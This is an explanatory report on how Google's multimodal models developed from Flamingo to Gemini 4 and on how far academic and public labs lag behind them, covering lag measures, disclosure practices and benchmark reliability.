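# Google's multimodal models and the lag of public research behind private AI labs

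## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

A multimodal model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, audio and video. *Multimodal AI puts on quite a show* (Lazzaro, 2023) gives an example from a Google manager in which a diner photographs the food and wine menus and asks the system for a pairing. A text-only chatbot could do this only if the diner typed out both menus.

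Companies have built most of the strongest multimodal models since about 2022, and Google has been prominent among them. In April 2022 its research arm DeepMind presented Flamingo, which answers questions about pictures and videos in text. DeepMind made Flamingo by joining a vision model to a language model (Clark 2022, *Import AI 293*). The vision model turns a picture into numbers, a connecting part converts those numbers into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes text that fits both the picture and the question. Other kinds of data can be added in the same way. PaLM-E, a Google model from 2023, combines text with images and readings from a robot's sensors (Clark, *Import AI 320*). Google's current models are called Gemini. (Jack Clark, who writes *Import AI*, is a co-founder of Anthropic, an AI company that competes with Google.)

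Developers train such a model by giving it an enormous number of examples, comparing each of its guesses with the right answer, and slightly adjusting the numbers inside it so that the next guess comes closer. The final numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who wants to run the model or inspect its workings needs them. People can copy weights like any other computer file. In 2023, the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models from Facebook (now Meta), leaked onto the internet. All four sizes together were a 240-gigabyte download, and Clark reports that two of them could run on a laptop.

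Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that developers use to train a model. It is like the person-hours of a building job, where a hundred workers for one day count the same as one worker for a hundred days. Developers do this arithmetic on accelerators, which are chips suited to AI calculations. The most common are GPUs, which are similar to the graphics card in a gaming computer. Google designs its own kind, the TPU.

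### Three claims in one

People often say that academic and public laboratories are several generations behind the companies in multimodal AI, that they lack the resources to catch up, and that they therefore cannot check what the companies report about their own systems. That sentence contains three claims:

1. Public labs are several generations behind private labs in multimodal models.
2. A shortage of resources causes the lag.
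3. Frontier models therefore escape independent evaluation.

A public lab here means a university, a government laboratory or a publicly funded institute. Institutes funded by charity are neither public nor commercial, and should be counted separately. A private lab is the AI research arm of a company, and a frontier model is one of the most capable models at the date under discussion. An evaluation is independent when the developer does not employ the testers or control what they ask or whether they can publish.

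One can accept some of these claims and reject others. Consumer groups that could not build a car can still buy one and crash-test it. Similarly, a university that could never train a Gemini model might still test one thoroughly if Google let it. How thoroughly depends on the kind of access. With black-box access, testers can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, roughly as anyone using a chatbot can. With white-box access, they can also inspect and alter the model's weights and internal activity. An outsider with neither has only the model card, the document in which the developer describes a model, its test results and its limits.

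A public lab with as many accelerators as Google would learn a great deal about large models, but it would still know little about Gemini if Google kept the weights private and published little. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, reports that big technology companies used to attract academics by promising that they could go on publishing. After the release of ChatGPT, the leading firms began asking employees to keep their results secret, and Google has shared little about how Gemini works.

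The lag could be real but have causes other than scarce resources. Universities may organise research in a way that does not suit large models, or academics may prefer other problems. In *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) call for more government funding, but they also argue that a professor with a small team of graduate students cannot match the pace and scale of industry, and they ask universities to reorganise.

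### Who makes the claim, and with what interest

Clark (2022) made an early version of the claim in a Twitter thread on 6 August that year. He wrote that most universities were "wildly behind the private labs in terms of infrastructure and scale", and that the cost of scale had turned large parts of research into private endeavours. He added that universities were becoming more dependent on companies, for example for access to their models through an API (a connection that lets a customer's program send requests to a company's model). Dependence on an API is a weakness for scientists who want to build models, but an API also gives researchers black-box access, which lets them test the models.

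In February 2024, Albergotti reports, Clark took the argument to Washington, warning lawmakers that academia was in danger of being left behind without billions of investment in its resources. He told Albergotti in an interview that if nobody finds a way to fund large-scale public computing, a narrow set of actors will end up with insights that are hard to publish. Clark's interest is hard to judge. His company, Anthropic, is one of those actors and withholds findings about capabilities for competitive reasons, so he was partly describing his own employer's conduct. But saying that universities have fallen behind also implies that firms like Anthropic are ahead, and such firms benefit from publicly funded science. Josh Albrecht of the startup Imbue told Albergotti that most of the successful AI companies are building on work from Google or academia.

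The fullest statement of the claim is a brief by Klyman and colleagues, published by the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) in December 2024. They write that no university can build a frontier system on a par with industry's. They attribute this to money, computing power and talent (and, in their summary, data), and say that companies have over 1,000 times the compute of universities and produce models 50 times larger. By their count, academia produced the most "notable" machine learning models each year until 2014, but in 2023 industry produced 51 and academia 15. These counts compare output but don't measure how far academia lags behind, because fifteen excellent models would count the same as fifteen poor ones.

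Stanford has an interest in the claim. The brief calls for more federal money for academic AI, shared public computing and new government-backed academic institutions, and a university such as Stanford could expect to benefit from all three. Its account of AI's history also leans toward academia. Klyman and colleagues open by saying that academics invented nearly all of AI's core technologies, whereas Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* credits researchers at Google with the Transformer, the 2017 design on which ChatGPT depends. None of this makes the claim false, and an institute at a well-funded university is in a good position to know what its researchers lack. But the sources supporting the claim overlap. Daniel Zhang, who told Albergotti that Stanford doctoral students often do not have enough compute for their theses, co-wrote the brief. The brief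 also draws on the AI Index, a Stanford HAI publication that Clark has worked on for years.

Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* has since restated the case, describing a market failure in which universities have too little compute and data, and the wrong mix of researchers and software engineers, to train people for large-model development.

Most of these statements concern building models and training students. The idea that frontier models escape scrutiny comes more from the academic literature, which states it cautiously. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) found that the divide in computing resources has coincided with a smaller share of academic-only teams in compute-intensive topics, especially foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks). They expect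 academia's role to shrink, but their subtitle poses the threat to academic scrutiny as a question. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, cites them as having shown that threat, but his own claim is more careful. He writes that groups without industrial-scale compute "may be unable to reproduce, scrutinise, or challenge claims about frontier systems", though they can still study smaller models and applications. His article is a narrative review and does not test what such groups can find out. It also says that researchers should be able to test claims without depending on the firms they are evaluating, a condition the crash-test comparison leaves out. A car tester can buy a car without the manufacturer's permission, but a model tester may need the company's permission, which the company can withdraw.

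These statements concern AI in general or large language models, so applying them to multimodal models is an inference that needs its own evidence. They are also mainly about the West, particularly the United States. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 290*, noted that well-resourced, government-linked researchers in China were planning very large models at a time when Western ones came mostly from the private sector. Klyman and colleagues compare money, chips and model sizes, while Clark tends to speak of years. Neither expresses the gap as a number of generations.

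### Open is not public

Much confusion about the lag comes from the word "open". An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whoever made it and whether or not the maker has released the training data. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code. Open weights give outsiders white-box access, which lets them run the model, inspect its internals and fine-tune it. But with the weights alone, they cannot retrain the model from scratch or be certain what data it was trained on, so they cannot check, for instance, whether that data included the questions of a test.

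Neither term refers to the kind of organisation that made the model, because companies make most of the leading open-weight models. Meta, whose Llama models almost anyone may use, was the one large exception to the secrecy Albergotti described. When Databricks, a software company, released its open language model DBRX, Clark wrote in *Import AI 367* that the field was dividing into an expensive closed frontier and a cheaper open tier.

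Public labs do sometimes produce open models of their own. In 2022, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing released GLM-130B, a language model that outperformed both OpenAI's GPT-3 and OPT, Facebook's open copy of it. Clark reports this in *Import AI 299* and adds that a local AI startup had donated the use of around 400 GPUs, so the most capable public model at that point depended on private hardware. Clark also remarked there that few universities had even tried to replicate the large models of the time, because of the computing power and technical skill required.

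Companies also release open models, so a measured gap between open and closed models is not a gap between universities and companies. In March 2023 Clark estimated that OpenChatKit, an open imitation of ChatGPT, was a few years behind the state of the art. A startup, Together, built it from a model by EleutherAI, an open research group. His estimate helps measure the gap between open and closed models, but it is almost no evidence about how far behind public labs were.

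It is also unclear whether a model counts as public if a university downloads a company's open weights, trains them a little further on its own data and publishes the result under its own name. The lag looks shorter if such models count than if only models trained from the beginning by a public lab do. Anyone who gives a figure for the lag should say which definition they used.

### Three ways to measure the lag

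The most familiar unit of lag is the generation, meaning one numbered release of a company's main model line, such as Gemini 2.5 or Gemini 3. The company decides when to release a model and what to call it, so the same delay can span different numbers of generations. A public lab that is one year behind is four generations behind if the company releases a new generation every three months, but only one behind if it releases one a year. Counting generations also requires deciding which of the company's older models the public one equals.

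The second measure, capability lag, is the time from when a private model first reaches a chosen score on a benchmark to when a public lab's model first matches it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking. If no public lab's model has matched the score yet, the lag is at least the time elapsed so far.

The test conditions also have to match, as Flamingo illustrates. DeepMind's own account, *Tackling multiple tasks with a single visual language model* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), compares the aim of learning from a few examples to a child recognising animals at the zoo after seeing a few pictures in a book. Across the 16 tasks DeepMind studied, Flamingo with four examples per task beat all earlier systems that learned from a handful of examples, according to the figures Clark quotes. On 7 of the tasks, Flamingo with 32 examples also beat the best systems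 trained for that one task on thousands of labelled examples. Whether Flamingo was ahead depended on the task and on which systems it was compared with. The same is true of any capability lag, and the problem is worse for multimodal models because a public model may match a private one on photographs but fall far behind on video.

Compute lag, the third measure, ignores test scores. It is the time the frontier took to grow from the computing power that public labs have now to what companies have now. If companies have R times as much as public labs, and the frontier has grown by a steady factor g each year, then

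lag in years = log R / log g.

In a hypothetical case with a hundredfold gap and tenfold growth a year, the lag is two years. If growth is fourfold a year instead, the same gap produces a lag of about 3.3 years. At tenfold growth, a gap ten times larger adds just one year to the lag.

These measures can differ widely, and one of the main reasons is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A public lab that distils a company's model can come close to that model's scores with a small fraction of the training compute, which reduces the lab's capability lag but not its compute lag. More efficient training methods have the same effect. Conversely, a large new cluster would reduce a lab's compute lag immediately, but its capability lag would stay the same until it had the data and engineers to train a good model.

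The choice of measure also affects how serious the problem sounds. A ratio of computing power is the most striking number that someone asking for accelerators can cite, but it also shrinks the most when converted into time, because the conversion is logarithmic.

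## How did Google's multimodal models develop, and what has Google disclosed about them?

In 2022 DeepMind published the design of Flamingo in enough detail for outsiders to imitate it. Google's documents on the Gemini models contain much less detail. The Flamingo paper is therefore useful both for understanding how a multimodal model works and for judging what Google has since withheld.

### How Flamingo works

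*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) started from two models that DeepMind had already trained. One was Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the weights whose count is the usual measure of a model's size). The other was a vision encoder, which turns pictures into numbers. DeepMind had trained the encoder on images paired with text, so that the numbers for an image would be close to those for its own text and far from those for other texts.

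Such an encoder can only score how well a picture and a text fit together. That is enough to sort photographs into categories that someone has listed in advance, but it cannot produce a description or answer an open question. A language model can write an answer but has no way of taking in the picture. The researchers froze both models, meaning that they left the existing weights as they were, and trained new parts to connect them. The path from picture to answer has four steps:

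1. The vision encoder turns the image into a grid of numbers describing its parts. For a video, it processes one frame per second, and a learned signal is added to each frame's numbers to mark its place in time.
2. A component called the Perceiver Resampler condenses the result into 64 visual tokens, however large the image or long the video. (A token is the unit that a language model works on. In text it is a word or part of a word.)
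3. New cross-attention layers, which sit between the existing layers of Chinchilla, bring the visual tokens into the text. At each position in the text, such a layer calculates how relevant each visual token is and adds a weighted mixture of them.
4. Chinchilla's own layers process the mixture and predict the next token of the answer.

The fixed number of 64 keeps the cost down, because a video takes no more work in the third step than a single photograph.

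New layers with random starting values would have fed noise into a working language model. To prevent this, the researchers put a gate on each one:

new text features = old text features + tanh(α) × cross-attention output

Here α is a number that the model learns, and it starts at zero. Since tanh(0) is also zero, the new layers at first add nothing, and Flamingo begins its training as an exact copy of Chinchilla. Visual information enters gradually as α moves away from zero. When the researchers removed the gate from a small test version, its overall score fell from 70.7 to 66.5 and training became unstable. (The overall score is the average, over five benchmarks, of the model's result as a percentage of the best published one.)

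Flamingo's training objective is the ordinary one for language models, extended to pictures. The model assigns a probability to a text y given images x by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens one after another:

p(y | x) = ∏ p(yₗ | y₍<ₗ₎, x₍≤ₗ₎)

Flamingo predicts each token from the text and images that precede it. Its cross-attention layers use only the most recent image, and information from earlier images reaches later tokens through the language model's processing of the preceding text. This design let Flamingo use up to 32 example images in a prompt, although its training sequences from web pages contained at most five.

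In an experiment directly relevant to what Google did later, the researchers trained the language model along with the new parts. The test version's overall score fell from 70.7 to 62.7, and to 57.8 when the language model started from random values. The researchers attributed the first drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while learning new ones.

DeepMind built Flamingo in three sizes, with 3, 9 and 80 billion parameters, and trained the largest on 1,536 of Google's TPU chips for 15 days. The training data came from the web: 43 million pages with their images left in place, about 2.1 billion images with accompanying text, and 27 million short videos with descriptions.

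Alayrac and colleagues also measured how much some of these ingredients contributed. When they replaced their own image-text pairs with LAION-400M, a public dataset, the test version's overall score fell from 70.7 to 66.4. The score was 64.9 with OpenAI's CLIP, a public vision encoder, and 53.4 without the web pages. The test version was a 3-billion-parameter model with a shortened training run, so the results may not hold for the largest model. Still, they give a rare estimate of what a university would have lost by substituting public parts. The loss was modest except for the web pages, which had no public substitute. DeepMind did not release Flamingo's weights, and outsiders later rebuilt the design as OpenFlamingo.

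### What the 16 tasks showed

The 16 benchmarks included tests of captioning images, answering questions about photographs and videos, holding a dialogue about pictures, and recognising hateful memes. The researchers used five while designing the model and held out the other eleven, because using a benchmark to make design choices tends to inflate the model's score on it.

On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, Flamingo scored 56.3 with no example images in the prompt, 63.1 with four and 67.6 with 32. Smaller versions scored lower with 32 examples, at 57.1 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 60.4 for the 9-billion-parameter model. The best system trained specifically for VQAv2, on 444,000 examples, scored 80.2. Flamingo scored 82.0 after DeepMind fine-tuned it on the same task.

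The Flamingo paper gives two counts of the tasks on which the model, with only 32 examples, beat specially trained systems. The count is six in the text but seven, the number Clark quoted, in the caption to the main table. The scores support six, and the seventh is probably RareAct, a video benchmark for which no specially trained system existed.

Flamingo's performance varied widely between tasks. With 32 examples, it reached 133 per cent of the best specialised model's score on NextQA, a test of answering questions about videos, and about 62 per cent on YouCook2, a test of describing cooking videos. It was also worse at classification than stand-alone vision models built only for that task.

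### From joined models to joint training

Google's next large systems also joined a vision model to a language model, but in different proportions. PaLI, from September 2022, combined a vision encoder of about 4 billion parameters with a language model of 13 billion, and handled text in more than 100 languages. PaLM-E, the robotics model of March 2023, had 562 billion parameters, with 540 billion in the language model PaLM and 22 billion in the vision encoder. The language model made up about three-quarters of PaLI's parameters and 96 per cent of PaLM-E's.

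These proportions help explain why the largest models that handle images are now built on language models. A company that has already trained a very large language model can add image processing with only a small fraction more parameters. A standalone vision model would require the same investment again, and it could not generate text about what it recognised.

Gemini 1.0, which Google announced on 6 December 2023, departed from the earlier approach in that Google trained it on text, images, audio and video together from the start. "Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models", the technical report, credits Flamingo and PaLI as inspirations for the model's image encoding and names joint training as the important difference. Gemini 1.0 took in video as a sequence of frames and audio as features of the sound itself, which keep information about tone that a transcript loses.

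Joint training was not an obvious improvement, because DeepMind had found in its Flamingo experiments that freezing the language model worked better than retraining it with its original text data mixed in. The Gemini 1.0 report contains no comparable experiment, so readers cannot tell whether joint training worked better for Gemini because of greater scale, better data or a change in method. A university deciding how to build its own multimodal model would have wanted that information.

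Google's usual phrase, "natively multimodal", applies mainly to its models' inputs. According to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the model accepts text, images, audio and video, up to about a million tokens at a time, but produces only text. By June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro could accept up to three hours of video in a single input, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Google has separate models for other kinds of output. Google DeepMind's list of *Model cards* includes Nano Banana and Imagen for images, Veo for video, Lyria for music, and Gemini Robotics, which continues the line of work that PaLM-E began.

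### Seven generations in under three years

Google usually offers each generation in more than one size. Pro models are larger, and Flash models are faster and cheaper. The table below lists the first model Google announced in each generation, even if access was limited at first.

| Generation | First model | Announced | Days since the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | Ultra, Pro and Nano | 6 December 2023 | – |
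| Gemini 1.5 | Pro | 15 February 2024 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Flash | 11 December 2024 | 300 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Pro | 25 March 2025 | 104 |
| Gemini 3 | Pro | 18 November 2025 | 238 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Flash | 19 May 2026 | 182 |
| Gemini 4 | Argon | 30 September 2026 | 134 |

The six intervals total 1,029 days and average about 172 days, or five and a half months. They range from just over two months to almost ten.

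The average time between Gemini generations depends heavily on which versions count as generations. Reuters' Cai treated Gemini 3 as the third generation and wrote that it had arrived 11 months after the second. Counting only whole-number versions gives an average of about 343 days. Google has also published model cards for Gemini 3.1, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8, and counting each of those as a generation lowers the average to about 103 days. A public lab two years behind Google would therefore be two, four or seven generations behind, depending on the count. The phrase "several generations behind" fits four or seven much better than two.

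Two of the seven generations never had a full release of the large model that their numbering implied. Google DeepMind notes in its list that Gemini 2.0 Pro came out only as an experimental model, and the list has no card for a Gemini 3.5 Pro.

Since September 2026 Google has named its models after chemical elements. Koray Kavukcuoglu, chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, announced the first, Argon, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reported that Google first gave Argon to a small group of testers, trusted partners and government users, then opened it to developers, businesses and paying subscribers two weeks later, on 13 October.

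More Gemini 4 models followed quickly. On 28 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced Carbon in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, calling it Google's strongest model. Only cybersecurity professionals in Google's Fairwind Program could use it until its general release on 10 November, according to International Business Times' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet, With Swarm Tool*. Google also released Hydrogen, a faster model for everyday tasks. On 18 November, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented Neon, a mid-sized model, in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. According to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, and it replaced Argon, which had been open to the public for only five weeks.

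### Where Google has trailed

Google has not led the field throughout this period. Cai reported that when Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, executives pointed to its first places on several popular leaderboards. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) presented the launch as the latest step in an effort nearly two years old. Nine days later, Wallstreetcn's *How can Gemini turn the tide?* (2025) reported that Kavukcuoglu had admitted on camera that Google had been left behind and had described a long effort to catch up. Wallstreetcn is a Chinese financial outlet, so the wording of the interview may have shifted in translation. But the admission is more credible than a boast would be, because it went against his employer's interest.

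Google did not keep its lead. At its developer conference in May 2026, it released Gemini 3.5 Flash and promised the larger 3.5 Pro for the following month, according to Latent Space's *Google I/O 2026* (2026). Google missed that date. In September it said it no longer planned to release 3.5 Pro, according to The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*. Its most recent Pro model was then still Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February. The article described Argon as an attempt to regain ground lost to OpenAI and Anthropic.

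Argon closed much of the gap. It matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 60 per cent of the cost per task on the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. Artificial Analysis also measured a hallucination rate of 15 per cent for Argon, against 54 per cent for Astra. But Argon trailed Astra on FrontierSWE, a software-engineering test, and trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*.

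Neon's results were similarly mixed. Google reported that it came third on the Intelligence Index, with 61 points. Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ* listed Google's published comparisons, in which Neon beat Opus 5.5 (59) and GPT-6.2 Sol (57) on the index. Neon trailed Opus 5.5 on two coding tests and GPT-6.2 Sol on Chartography. Judging by its name, Chartography measures chart reading, and it is the only one of these tests that clearly involves images.

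AI labs now compete publicly mostly on coding, office work and cybersecurity. Google says that Argon is strong at reading charts and following long videos, but the rankings that made headlines contain little information about either skill. They are a poor guide to who leads in multimodal work, and a poorer one to how far public labs lag in it. They do show that a public lab's distance from Google can differ from its distance from the frontier. In the summer of 2026, Google would have been somewhat easier for a public lab to catch than OpenAI or Anthropic.

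### From research paper to model card

The Flamingo paper gives pseudocode for the new layers, the size and origin of each dataset, and measurements of the effect of removing individual parts. The Gemini 1.0 report is longer but describes the architecture in only a few paragraphs, as a Transformer with an input limit of 32,000 tokens and unspecified improvements for stable training and efficient inference. Google gave parameter counts for the two Nano models (1.8 billion and 3.25 billion), which were small enough to run on phones, but not for Pro or Ultra.

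Google also disclosed that the Gemini 2.5 models are sparse mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called "experts". The total number of parameters can therefore be many times the number used for any one token. This makes the missing figures a bigger obstacle, because an outsider who guessed a model's total size would still not know how much computation it took to train.

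Google distinguishes between technical reports and model cards. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) compares technical reports to academic papers, describes model cards as a source of essential information, and refers readers who want more to the Gemini 2.5 report. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for information about the architecture. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) improved on its predecessors and notes that it includes more about training data, distribution and intended uses, but its entry on architecture is brief.

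| Document | Architecture | Parameters | Training data | Training compute | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alayrac and colleagues on Flamingo, 2022 | Every component, with pseudocode | 3, 9 and 80 billion | Origin and size of each dataset | Number of chips and days | Private |
| Gemini 1.0 report, 2023 | A few paragraphs | Nano models only | Kinds of data | Types of chip, no total | Private |
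| Google on Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Sparse mixture of experts, in outline | No figure | Kinds of data | Type of chip, no total | Private |
| Google on Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | Sparse mixture of experts, in brief | No figure | Kinds of data | TPUs, no total | Private |

Google has not released the weights of any model in the table, but it used to disclose more about how its models were built. The Flamingo paper gave enough detail for a well-equipped group to attempt its own version and test DeepMind's explanation of the results, which the Gemini documents do not. They also give no total for training compute, so anyone calculating a compute lag behind Gemini has to rely on outside estimates.

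Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose. One of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, also co-wrote the Stanford brief on academia's role. A developer gets one point for each of 100 items it makes public, such as the size of a model or the sources of its data. Google scored 40 in October 2023 for the language model PaLM 2, 47 in May 2024 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and 41 in December 2025.

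For comparison, the average scores were 37, 58 and about 41. Google began slightly above the average, fell 11 points below it when other companies became more open, and was about level with it after the average dropped. The compilers revised many of the items for the 2025 edition, so Google's six-point fall is weak evidence that it had become more secretive. The evidence that Google disclosed little is stronger, because it left more than half of the items undisclosed in every edition. The index gives credit for publishing information whether or not it is correct, so a higher score would not have made Google's benchmark results more reliable.

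### What Google does release

Alongside Gemini, Google publishes a family of open-weight models called Gemma. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest generation, which ranges from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters and includes some mixture-of-experts models. All the models handle images as well as text and have a "thinking mode" in which they write out their reasoning before answering.

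The most unusual Gemma 4 model has 12 billion parameters and no separate encoder. Small image patches and raw audio go straight into the main network, which learns to interpret them. This design has neither the vision encoder nor the resampler that Flamingo used four years earlier. Google has not said whether the current Gemini models work the same way, so Gemma 4 is evidence of what Google's researchers can do, but only weak evidence of how Gemini works.

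Anyone can download Gemma 4's weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the download page for the largest version, lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows people to alter the model and use it commercially. Google has also published a summary of Gemma 4's training data in the format that European Union law prescribes. That document, *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), states that Gemma 4 is not a modification of an earlier model. This rules out a trimmed or further-trained Gemini, but not distillation from one. Gemma is open-weight rather than fully open because Google has published a summary of the training data, not the data itself.

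PaliGemma, named after PaLI and Gemma, is an older open-weight family that attaches a vision encoder to a Gemma language model. PaliGemma 2, from December 2024, is the latest version in Google's list of model cards. The main Gemma models have accepted images since Gemma 3, which probably removed most of the need for a successor to PaliGemma 2. Google has continued to add other specialised models, including DiffusionGemma in June 2026 and EmbeddingGemma 2 in October.

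The version numbers that Gemma and Gemini share can be misleading. Google's card for Gemma 4 dates from April 2026, six months before Gemini 4, when the newest Gemini models were in the 3.1 series. Google describes Gemma as lightweight and Gemini as its most intelligent family. The largest Gemma model accepts text and images but not audio, which only three of the smaller versions support. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts text, images, audio and video. Google publishes parameter counts for Gemma but not for Gemini, so nobody outside the company can say exactly how much larger Gemini is.

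## How far behind are academic and public multimodal models?

How far public models lag behind Google's depends mainly on the task. In December 2025, the best charity-funded model scored about as well on still images as a Gemini model nine months older, but it was two years behind on exam questions that require reasoning about a picture. A Swiss public model released in October 2026 was nearly three years behind on the same exam. On long videos, the public and charity-funded models compared below had not matched even the oldest Gemini model tested, and none of them generates video.

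### Measuring the lag

To find the capability lag of a public model, start from its score on a benchmark:

lag = date of the public model − date of the first Google model with about the same score

The lag in generations is the number of Gemini generations that Google announced between the two dates. A negative lag means that the public model reached the score first. Sometimes even the oldest Google model in a comparison scores higher than the public one, so the lag is at least the time between their releases.

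The scores used to measure this gap are unreliable. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang et al., 2026) reports results for its own model, Molmo2-8B, and for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. (Christopher Clark, who led the work, is not the Jack Clark who writes *Import AI*.) *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) later retested both models for comparison with its own.

| Benchmark | Molmo2-8B, tested by Clark and colleagues | Molmo2-8B, tested by Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, as given by Clark and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, tested by Xu and colleagues |
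|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 93.2 | 69.1 | 96.1 | 95.7 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 80.1 | 53.6 | 83.1 | 83.6 |
| MMMU (university-level exam questions) | 53.0 | 52.6 | 69.6 | 53.9 |
| MathVista (maths with pictures) | 58.9 | 63.9 | 77.2 | 79.6 |

Molmo2 lost 24 points on documents in the second test, while Qwen lost almost nothing. Qwen lost 16 points on the exam questions. Differences in prompts, image resolution or the length of reasoning allowed could each have caused these drops. The measured lag depends heavily on which score is used. Molmo2 beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on documents (91.5) by its makers' figure, but is 22 points behind in the second test. Xu and colleagues also report that their model, Apertus, leads the fully open models on documents with 84.8. If they had used Molmo2's published score, Apertus would have come second.

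Marking rules can matter even more. EuroVLM, a European open model, scored 15.8 on AI2D, a test about science diagrams. The score was low because the marking program accepted only the letter of the correct option, and EuroVLM answered in sentences about three-quarters of the time. When Xu and colleagues marked the same answers with a more tolerant program, the score was 64.3.

Training on questions similar to a benchmark's also helps a model score well. Many benchmarks come with a separate set of training questions, and Molmo2's training data includes those of several benchmarks it was later tested on, among them AI2D, InfoVQA and ChartQA, which tests chart reading. This is accepted in the field, but it teaches a model the kind of answer that scores well. Outsiders cannot tell whether Gemini was also trained on such questions, or on the test questions themselves, because Google does not publish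 its training data.

In the comparison by Clark and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.1 on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. DeepMind's Flamingo had scored 67.6 three years earlier, with 32 examples. Google's models almost certainly did not get worse at understanding photographs. VQAv2 gives credit only for answers that match the short ones people wrote, and Flamingo's 32 examples showed it that format.

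Saturated tests, on which most models already score near the top, understate the lag. POPE tests whether a model claims to see objects that are not in the picture. Pixtral, an open-weight model from September 2024, scored 85.5 on it, and Apertus scored 86.1 two years later, so POPE is of little use for measuring what changed in between.

Many scores also come from the models' own developers. Clark and colleagues used published results where they existed and ran the remaining tests themselves. They warn that developers do not always disclose their prompts or how many video frames they used, so the paper's Gemini scores may come from different set-ups.

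### Flamingo and its public copy

Flamingo is the best case to examine in detail because a largely academic team set out to copy it. DeepMind presented Flamingo in April 2022, and the first version of OpenFlamingo followed eleven months later, in March 2023. *OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) reported scores for a family of five models in August 2023, sixteen months after the original. Most of the team worked at universities, including Washington and Stanford, though two members had posts at Google DeepMind.

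The OpenFlamingo team followed DeepMind's published design but used public components. The vision encoder was OpenAI's CLIP, the language models were small open ones, and the training data came from two public collections. One of them, Multimodal C4, contains 101 million sequences of text and images from the web. DeepMind's own collection of web pages had no public substitute in 2022, but Multimodal C4 filled that gap within about a year. OpenFlamingo did not accept video.

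The largest OpenFlamingo has 9 billion parameters, about a ninth of Flamingo's 80 billion. The team trained each model on 64 GPUs, while DeepMind used 1,536 TPUs for its largest. The GPUs belonged to the company Stability AI, so even the academic copy depended on private hardware. A different group, led by Hugo Laurençon of the company Hugging Face, built the full-size copy that Gao and colleagues mention.

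Gao and colleagues report that their models reached between 80 and 89 per cent of the performance of the corresponding Flamingo models, averaged over seven datasets. They compared their 9-billion-parameter model with DeepMind's model of the same size, but not with the 80-billion-parameter model that set the records. The table adds that comparison, using the scores that Alayrac and colleagues published for models with 32 examples in the prompt.

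| Benchmark | OpenFlamingo-9B | Flamingo-9B | Flamingo-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (captions) | 99.5 | 106.3 | 113.8 |
| Flickr-30K (captions) | 61.3 | 72.8 | 75.4 |
| VQAv2 (questions about photographs) | 53.3 | 60.4 | 67.6 |
| OK-VQA (questions needing outside knowledge) | 42.4 | 51.0 | 57.8 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 23.8 | 32.6 | 37.9 |
| VizWiz (photographs by blind people) | 44.0 | 44.0 | 49.8 |
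| HatefulMemes (classification) | 53.8 | 63.5 | 70.0 |

On average, OpenFlamingo-9B reached 87 per cent of Flamingo-9B's score under these conditions and 78 per cent of Flamingo-80B's. These percentages understate the gap. On HatefulMemes, where random guessing would score 50, OpenFlamingo reached 85 per cent of Flamingo-9B's score and 77 per cent of Flamingo-80B's, but it was only 3.8 points better than chance, against 13.5 for Flamingo-9B and 20 for Flamingo-80B.

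With no example images in the prompt, OpenFlamingo slightly beat Flamingo-9B on COCO (79.5 to 79.4) and VQAv2 (52.7 to 51.8), so the capability lag for those two results was at most sixteen months. The lag was longer for Flamingo-9B's overall performance, and longer still for Flamingo-80B's, because OpenFlamingo never matched either.

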